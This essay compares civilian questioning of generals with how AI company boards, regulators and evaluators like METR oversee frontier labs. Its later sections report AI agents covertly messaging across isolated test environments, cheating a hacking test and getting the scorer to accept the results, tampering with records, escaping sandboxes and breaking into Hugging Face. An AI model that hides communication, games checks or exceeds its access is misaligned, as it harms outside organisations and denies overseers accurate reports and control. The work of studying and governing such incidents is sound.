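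Caine's reported warning about a long war has therefore proved correct. He also seems to have been right about munitions. The Washington Post has reported heavy use of Tomahawk missiles and of Patriot interceptors, which shoot down missiles and drones, though the administration says reports of shortages are inaccurate.

Unnamed sources told CNN's Zachary Cohen that by August Caine was privately telling other advisers the United States needed an "off-ramp" (*Trump's top general is 'looking for an off-ramp' from Iran war*, 2026). He thought that airpower alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's aims and that escalation could backfire. Trump did hold back from escalating that summer, after Middle Eastern allies told him they feared Iranian attacks on their oil and gas facilities.

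### How a commander records a "non-concur"

American officers have a routine way to object in writing to where the Pentagon sends their forces. A classified system, which War on the Rocks dates to around 2005, governs how the secretary of defense divides ships, aircraft and troops among the regional commands. If Central Command needs to keep an aircraft carrier that Pacific Command wants back, the proposed extension appears in the Secretary of Defense Orders Book. The book usually comes out twice a month and shows where forces are and which are available.

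The service chiefs and the regional commanders whose forces are involved then "concur" or "non-concur" with the order. Those who concur may add a warning about the risk, and those who non-concur explain how the order would harm other missions. The chairman also reviews the book. The secretary decides, and officers who objected still carry out the decision.

The August 14, 2026, edition kept some troops in the Middle East through September and others into 2027. Two articles made the responses public: a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Military leaders warn Hegseth against extending Iran war operations* (2026), and a follow-up by Lamothe and Horton (2026), *Pentagon cuts access to classified information amid Iran war concerns*. Both relied on unnamed people familiar with the classified document.

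| Officer | Response | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| General Alexus Grynkewich, European Command | Non-concur | Lending ships and surveillance aircraft had weakened defense of the US homeland |
| General Francis Donovan, Southern Command | Non-concur | The same |
| Admiral Samuel Paparo, Pacific Command | Non-concur | He had to supply too much, including a carrier group and destroyers |
| Admiral Daryl Caudle, head of the Navy | Non-concur | The Navy could not keep this up with no end date |
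| General Kenneth Wilsbach, head of the Air Force | Concur | Significant risk |
| General Christopher LaNeve, acting head of the Army | Concur | Significant risk |

All four objectors were giving up forces or straining to supply them, so they had a stake in the decision. Their objections to the deployments did not necessarily mean that they thought the war was a mistake. Caudle's case was the easiest to check because he gave a figure, saying that barely a quarter of the Navy's destroyers were ready to deploy.

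Hegseth's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called much of the Post's article inaccurate but did not say which parts. He said that "non-concurs are standard" and that Hegseth "sees them constantly". One of the Post's sources thought that some of the August responses were unusually frank. Someone with access to earlier editions could check by counting the objections and reading the explanations, but within days the Pentagon made this harder by removing decades of these documents from a classified network that many defense officials use. Restricting access may prevent leaks, but a former official told the Post that it would also slow urgent planning.

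### Did the military narrow Trump's options?

In the Yorktown Institute's *The President's Military Options Are Dangerously Limited*, Seth Cropsey argues that the United States failed to achieve its aims in Iran because military culture increasingly intrudes on policy, and that officers tend to choose the wars they want to fight. He thinks no president should depend on the chairman as the only official source of military advice. He also wants officers to say which option they consider most viable, which Caine reportedly did not do before the war.

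Cropsey is right that one adviser is too few, though the law lets the other chiefs offer advice. But Trump decided whom to invite to his meetings, and he could have called Cooper at any time. CNN's sources also said that bombing power plants or bridges was unlikely to make Iran give in, and that a ground invasion could kill thousands of Americans. These reasons for the lack of good options in August had little to do with military culture. The sources may have shared Caine's caution, so a president who suspected them of bias could have asked a separate group of officers to make the best case for escalation.

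### Dismissals and candor

The Iran war took place while Hegseth was removing senior officers. By October 29, nearly two dozen generals, admirals and other military leaders had lost their jobs or retired under pressure, according to Miller's *Hegseth fires top Pentagon military planner* (2026). Hegseth has also blocked or delayed at least 80 senior promotions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Hegseth's Unmaking of the U.S. Military* (2026). He said in September that firings and job cuts had eliminated about one in five generals and admirals (CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department* (2026)). When Myers asked about the cut in December for *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* (2026), neither Hegseth's office nor the services would comment.

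In October Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's head of strategy and planning. *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026) reported that Sylvia was suspected of leaking, while *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) cited an anonymous source who attributed the firing to a loss of confidence. Sylvia's predecessor had left about a year earlier after reportedly clashing with Hegseth for months. If Sylvia did leak secrets, his dismissal is weak evidence about whether Hegseth punishes honest advice.

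Vice Admiral Nancy Lacore, whom Hegseth dismissed in August 2025, said that some of the replacements might just tell him what he wants to hear (Yemi (2026), in *Trump official humiliated by Navy chief he fired in brutal takedown*). She knows the Navy's senior ranks well, but she has a grievance and has since won a seat in Congress. Two retired officers told the Council on Foreign Relations that the firings were politicizing the military. According to the Council's article, officers now have to worry that carrying out one administration's orders could end their careers under the next. That fear could make them reluctant to put any opinion in writing.

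The August orders book is the best evidence that officers still speak up. Four of the most senior commanders objected in writing after a year and a half of dismissals. But they used a routine procedure to object to losing forces, which is safer than telling a president that his war will fail. The officers who kept quiet left no record, so nobody outside the Pentagon can say how many there were.

### Probing and pressure

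When Churchill questioned the Victor exercise and Rumsfeld questioned the invasion plan, both men thought their officers' numbers were too high. A leader who suspects a mistake will naturally push in one direction. Questions turn into pressure when the officer learns that only one answer will end them. A leader can guard against this by asking how the preferred answer might be wrong. Rumsfeld could have asked what would happen if the invasion force was big enough to reach Baghdad but too small to control it. Trump could have asked Caine what the United States would do if Iran was still fighting in September.

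Officers also watch what happens to colleagues who disagree. Churchill promoted Brooke after their argument. Leaders must still be able to dismiss generals, and Lincoln dismissed several, but his officers could usually connect the firings to lost battles or missed chances. The Pentagon has not explained why it dismissed Lacore. When officers have to guess why a colleague was fired, some will conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it was for disagreeing.

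## What the boards of AI companies learn from technical staff

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, much as a president can dismiss a general. On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned to the job five days later.

OpenAI is one of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its directors have the final say over what it trains and releases, but its researchers know far more about how the models behave. The directors work part-time and hear about the research mostly through the executives they are supposed to supervise. Researchers can also leave for a competitor far more easily than a military officer can join another country's army.

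### The removal of Sam Altman

A nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI in 2023. Four of its members voted to remove Altman: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. At the time, they gave the public no examples of what he had concealed. Toner gave some on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

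The ChatGPT example is the weakest of these, because OpenAI did not expect a hit and an executive could innocently have thought the launch too minor to mention. Inaccurate information about safety processes is much more serious, because directors who do not know which checks exist cannot ask whether anyone carried them out.

In October 2025, Sutskever testified in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all her claims with the other people involved. Where he was only repeating Murati, the directors had one witness, although they seemed to have two senior technical executives in agreement. Goldman's novice is in the same position when listening to followers who repeat what their guru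 says.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed their letter. The employees had not seen the memo, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. Publishing the memo would have exposed Murati, whom the directors had just made interim chief executive. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but, like the presidents Payne studied, lacked the support to use it. Unlike Bush before the surge, they gave almost no warning to the staff and investors whose support they needed.

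The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old directors had acted within their authority but hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, had led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board the day it published the summary, and it did not release the full report.

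Even if the summary is right that safety was not the reason, the directors may still have been poorly informed about it. A board that distrusts its chief executive has to doubt his reports on every subject, including safety.

### Who briefs OpenAI's directors now

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose first job was to examine the company's safety practices. Carrier Management (2024) reported that its members included the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight. They understood the technology, but they were reviewing their own work, as Burke and Dulles had done in the Bay of Pigs inquiry. That September OpenAI made the committee one of outside directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI promised the full board periodic briefings.

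OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the corporation's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security, and the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release.

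A question usually passes through two other groups before it reaches the committee. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees the decision. This process leaves open whether the committee hears from researchers who disagreed with the recommendation, or meets any of them without executives present.

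The best evidence that the committee does more than receive papers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested delays to two models, and that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. These requests resemble Cohen's probing, since the directors asked for evidence before they would approve. But OpenAI has not said which models were involved or what worried the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether the directors found a problem the staff had missed.

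Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by groups that opposed the restructuring, published that testimony in a September audit of how OpenAI was keeping its promises. The audit found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The company must supply the Foundation with staff and resources, but the agreement setting out how is secret. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The committee may have help that nobody has announced. If it doesn't, its part-time directors, like Lloyd George, are questioning specialists without anyone of their own who can check the figures.

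In September, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a large customer. A customer may know the products well but also has a reason to want the next model soon.

The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, from 2017 to 2021, and helped develop a widely used method of training models on human judgements. He will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano can probably follow technical arguments that Taylor would have to take on trust, but he will depend on current staff to tell him what has changed since he left. He also advises the US government's center for testing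 AI models, where he will now stay out of all model evaluations.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company. Christiano was one of the first trustees.

Under Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, since revised, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had adequate safeguards. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the trust their decision, the report on the model's capabilities, and the comments of internal and outside reviewers. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic also committed to having its board approve changes to the policy, and calls it rare for an AI company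 to promise its board specific information or powers.

This rule is good because it lets directors see the reviewers' criticism as well as management's conclusion. But the executives had already decided by then, and a trustee who found a flaw could not personally block the release. The trust's main power is over who sits on the board, and changing the board is a slow way to correct a mistake about one model.

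Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so the directors with the final say are also responsible for search, advertising and cloud computing. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigns decisions about dangerous capabilities to internal councils, including one on safety and responsibility and another on the risks of very advanced AI. Council members are much closer to the research than an outside director could be, but they work for the company they are checking. The framework does not give Alphabet's directors a role in this process, so what they learn about a particular model depends on what executives choose to tell them.

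### What the staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's arrangements failed in a serious case in the summer of 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing in supposedly separate environments were leaving each other messages on an improvised message board from May 12. A team noticed this that month but did not understand its importance. On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity to a test of hacking skills and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents were responsible.

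Staff cannot explain to a board what they do not understand themselves. But even a director with no training in computer science, on hearing in May that isolated agents were exchanging messages, could have asked why they were able to and whether the tests should continue before anyone knew the reason. OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

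### Two pauses in training

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI gave two reasons, both based on evidence from its own people: the attack on Hugging Face and a new model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how internal tests and expert assessments led the company to conclude on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. By September 1, after more tests, it had decided that Astra did reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

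The August 18 announcement uses "we" throughout and does not mention the board or its committee, but it does give certain employees the power to stop work. An automated system monitors the models during training and testing and sends serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the monitoring relies partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which other research has found does not always reflect what the model is trying to do. Pachocki told the magazine that OpenAI trains its models in a way meant to keep them from hiding their intentions in this reasoning.

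Employees need the power to stop a run because part-time directors can't meet within half an hour. But a restart usually takes days or weeks to prepare, so a committee could examine the evidence first. Restarting can also involve the conflict that the restructuring agreements were meant to settle, because delay is expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

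Employees may also have influenced the August decision by quitting or threatening to quit. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and several other senior safety staff had already left. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but the company says the team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers the dispute. Directors depend on such people for evidence, so turnover can hurt the board even if the company replaces everyone who leaves. Toner, who had criticized OpenAI for years, called the pause a positive sign.

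A second pause followed a month later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says it ran from September 20 to October 1 and began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The public learned of the pause on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report published by KQED. If the start date OpenAI later gave is right, training had already been stopped for five days. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" but did not say who had to be confident.

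Some of the evidence for restarting came from AI models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks after training resumed, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defenses. The models found new routes to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are supposed to seal a program off from the rest of a computer. A director who wanted to know how thorough this search was would have to question the engineers about the models' work as well as their own.

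OpenAI's published explanations are clearer about the evidence behind the pauses than about who decided on them. Executives and staff probably made both decisions, because they ran the training and had the evidence first. The committee could have approved the pauses, or pressed for them, without any public record of it.

### Safety cases and the right to read them

During the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether training should start or continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* borrows the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

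*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu (卜), describes how OpenAI's guidelines require a training run to be reviewed. The team running the training argues that it has reduced the risk of bad behavior, sealed off the model and set up adequate monitoring. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

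A single veto gives the head of safety more power than an American commander has when he "non-concurs" with an order. The dissent report also avoids one of Team B's faults, because the people it criticizes can answer in writing before anyone decides. But its author works for the same company as they do and may depend on the same managers for promotion. The procedure depends on candid reports, and a dissenter who expects to work with the training team next year has a reason to soften the criticism. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

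The Safety and Security Committee is to have access to the safety-case documents, and auditors are to have enough access to verify them. The board of 2023 had to rely on roughly what the chief executive summarized for it, so this gives directors more information. But the guidelines, as Bu describes them, give the vetoes to executives and do not require the committee to approve a case before training begins. Kolter and Christiano could read the documents and ask to meet the author of a dissent, provided they receive the documents while there is still time to stop the training run.

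## What regulators and outside evaluators learn about AI companies

OpenAI's directors can ask to see a safety case before a training run begins, but governments mostly learn about a model when its developer offers it for testing, releases it or reports an accident. Several governments now have legal rights to more information, though the closest outside examination of an AI company so far happened because the company agreed to it.

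### What governments can demand

| Body or law | Must companies cooperate? | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Documents and answers, and access to the model if those fall short |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Models that companies choose to submit |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No, under its original agreements | Models that companies choose to submit |
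| California's SB 53 | Yes | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). New York's law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

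The UK institute tests models for dangerous abilities but has no legal right to them, so it may test most of the important models and still miss the one that most needs testing. On December 3 Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, wrote in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". But Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model.

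The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the U.S. Commerce Department, began by testing models under voluntary agreements. Ruberry describes growing concern about how little the Trump administration has disclosed of its newer AI security framework. With so little disclosed, it is hard to judge how much the federal government now learns about AI companies.

Officials also need staff who can tell a good answer from an evasive one. At the end of July the EU added a 38-person enforcement team to the AI Office. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs paying up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but well below what the leading companies pay.

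### The Commission's questions about escaped agents

Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic said its own models had entered the systems of three other organizations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents. The EU AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a report by Euronews.

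A second round of requests asked how many such incidents had happened, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The replies arrived on November 24. The next day a Commission spokesman refused to tell reporters the number of incidents, so officials presumably know a basic fact that the public does not.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might decide in December or January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

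The EU's AI Office may not have the power to act on these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act clearly does not apply to such work. An unnamed Commission official replied that the act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, and noted that Hugging Face has European customers. Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could also treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If Scannell is right, the AI Office has much more power over a finished product than over the experiments in which these accidents happened.

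### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Before release, customers cannot report the model's faults, independent researchers cannot test it, and laws that take effect at release may not cover it. Meanwhile, the company's researchers may be using it to build the next model. Evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI development has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, cannot show how large the speedup is.

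Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Scores for unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend. An official who followed every public release could have drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate data.

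California's law requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the company both makes the assessment and writes the summary, so state officials know roughly as much as a board member who hears only from the chief executive.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has come closest to closing this gap. From August 12 to October 29, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed some 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing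 power, headcount and AI use. That is about six months' work for one person on one question about one company. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team saw test results for unreleased models but neither asked to try the models nor was given the chance. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

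The estimate depends partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. An official who heard only "twice as fast" would miss most of this uncertainty.

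METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these estimates little weight. Brinsa points out that a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

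Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but without the evidence readers cannot check METR's main conclusion.

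Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion. A regulator with a legal right to the data could have insisted on finishing it.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

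METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Like the "fair chance" that the Joint Chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs plan, the public wording was defensible but left out the number readers most needed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

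METR (2026) had been harsher in May about Anthropic's February report, writing that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not precise enough. METR's earlier research had found that people answering such surveys tend to be badly calibrated, much as Friedman found with national security officials.

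METR kept its access after the criticism. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). METR still acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's tolerance so far is encouraging, but an evaluator cannot count on it when a finding threatens a profitable release.

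### Six days at OpenAI

METR had much less time to study the attack on Hugging Face. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of their report as reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice because the first data had gaps.

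*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on July 7 to 13, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. It reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked throughout a test of hacking skills. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the results, and tried to tamper with records. An outsider could have learned much less from the break-in itself.

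The dates left out most of the earlier activity, including what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. There were far too many records for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on another OpenAI model to summarize them. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Churchill worried that staff officers would soften bad news before it reached him, and an investigator who reads only a model's summaries faces a similar risk.

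### Who may read the evidence

On November 27 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

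Byrne (2026) replied that day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. His argument is stronger, because a company can share information with a committee that agrees not to publish it and still keep it from competitors. Commons committees have a formal power to call for documents but little means of enforcing it. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

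Members of Parliament who obtained the documents would still need specialists to explain them, preferably including some who had not worked on the original report. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

### Proposals for closing the gap

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed regular independent audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would get secure access to non-public information so they could verify companies' claims about safety and security. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from time-limited checks of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor.

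Current practice is far from the highest level. METR wrote that the methods used in a 2025 review of another Anthropic report would not hold up against a developer who tried to game them. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, and, as with Team B, whoever picks the reviewers can influence the result. Illinois's audit requirement will prevent companies from refusing an audit, but they may still be able to choose a friendly auditor.

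In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators could pay higher salaries than the civil service and would compete to find better methods.

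Private regulators might compete to be the most lenient. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would check the regulators' results and could withdraw their licenses. This could work for common accidents, which officials can count, but it would work less well for rare catastrophes, because a careless regulator could go years without one. The government would then need its own experts to judge the regulators' methods, and the shortage of such experts is a main reason for hiring private regulators.

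Exchanging staff would put people who understand the companies inside government, and people who understand government inside the companies. The danger is capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee, perhaps because they hope to work in it. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

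In a more senior case in Britain, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying job at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. Rules on disclosure and waiting periods would reduce the risk, but strict ones could discourage the specialists governments most need to recruit.

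According to The Decoder, METR has suggested that companies systematically log incidents in which AI agents misbehave, and that independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the company's investigation. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is based on a trial that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to join.

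Logs would help an investigator see whether an incident was part of a pattern, which was difficult in the Hugging Face investigation because of its dates. But employees can log only what they notice, and a company that decides which incidents are serious can keep an embarrassing one from outside review. A legal duty to report would limit that discretion. Officials could also investigate a random sample of incidents from the full log, regardless of how important the company considered them.

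## Applying the questioning practices to AI companies

The boards and regulators of AI companies could borrow seven practices from the civilian leaders who oversaw their commanders well. They could demand numbers and assumptions, speak to staff below senior management, keep their own experts, commission a second assessment, ask for options the specialists did not propose, record dissent, and replace executives.

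No published study seems to have tested how well ideas about civilian control fit the oversight of AI companies. The nearest work is by Rosa Brooks, a law professor who has held senior posts at the Pentagon. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, argues that scholars of civil-military relations treat the armed forces as the only body able to coerce a whole society, although technology companies and very rich individuals now have some of that power. Her main example is Elon Musk, whose refusal to provide satellite internet in Crimea hampered a planned Ukrainian attack in 2022. She does not ask whether methods of questioning generals would also work on engineers, so the case for using those methods on AI companies is an inference from military history.

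### Asking for numbers and talking to researchers

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a standard for companies' answers about who controls their AI systems. An answer should name the person who made the decision and include a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a means of stopping the system that someone has used or tested. A board needs no new power to demand numbers. The EU's AI Office can also insist on them, but the US federal testing center depends on companies' cooperation.

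Companies may game any number that matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. An AI company could likewise reduce its count of serious incidents by calling more of them minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, though a company could inflate that with trivial changes.

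Directors can also ask to meet the researchers who ran a test without the researchers' managers in the room. Outside evaluators already talk to staff, under restrictions. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

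This rule keeps one employee's mistake or grudge out of a public report. OpenAI's 2023 board, which relied heavily on one executive's unchecked evidence, would have benefited from a similar rule. But doubts that researchers have never written down are hard to confirm independently, and hearing such doubts is a major reason to talk to staff.

These conversations will fail if researchers fear for their jobs, or if directors mistake an office feud for a safety problem. They may also become less informative as AI does more of the research and fewer employees know what happened in an experiment. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a chief executive replaces employees with AI systems loyal only to him.

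### Hiring experts and commissioning a second assessment

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could hire a few engineers who report only to its members. They would need access to raw test results and a budget that the company's executives could not cut. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that astronauts' lives depend on. Governments can hire such people too, though they pay less. Either way, the experts' knowledge will go out of date unless they keep working with current models, and some will hope for a job at the company they are checking.

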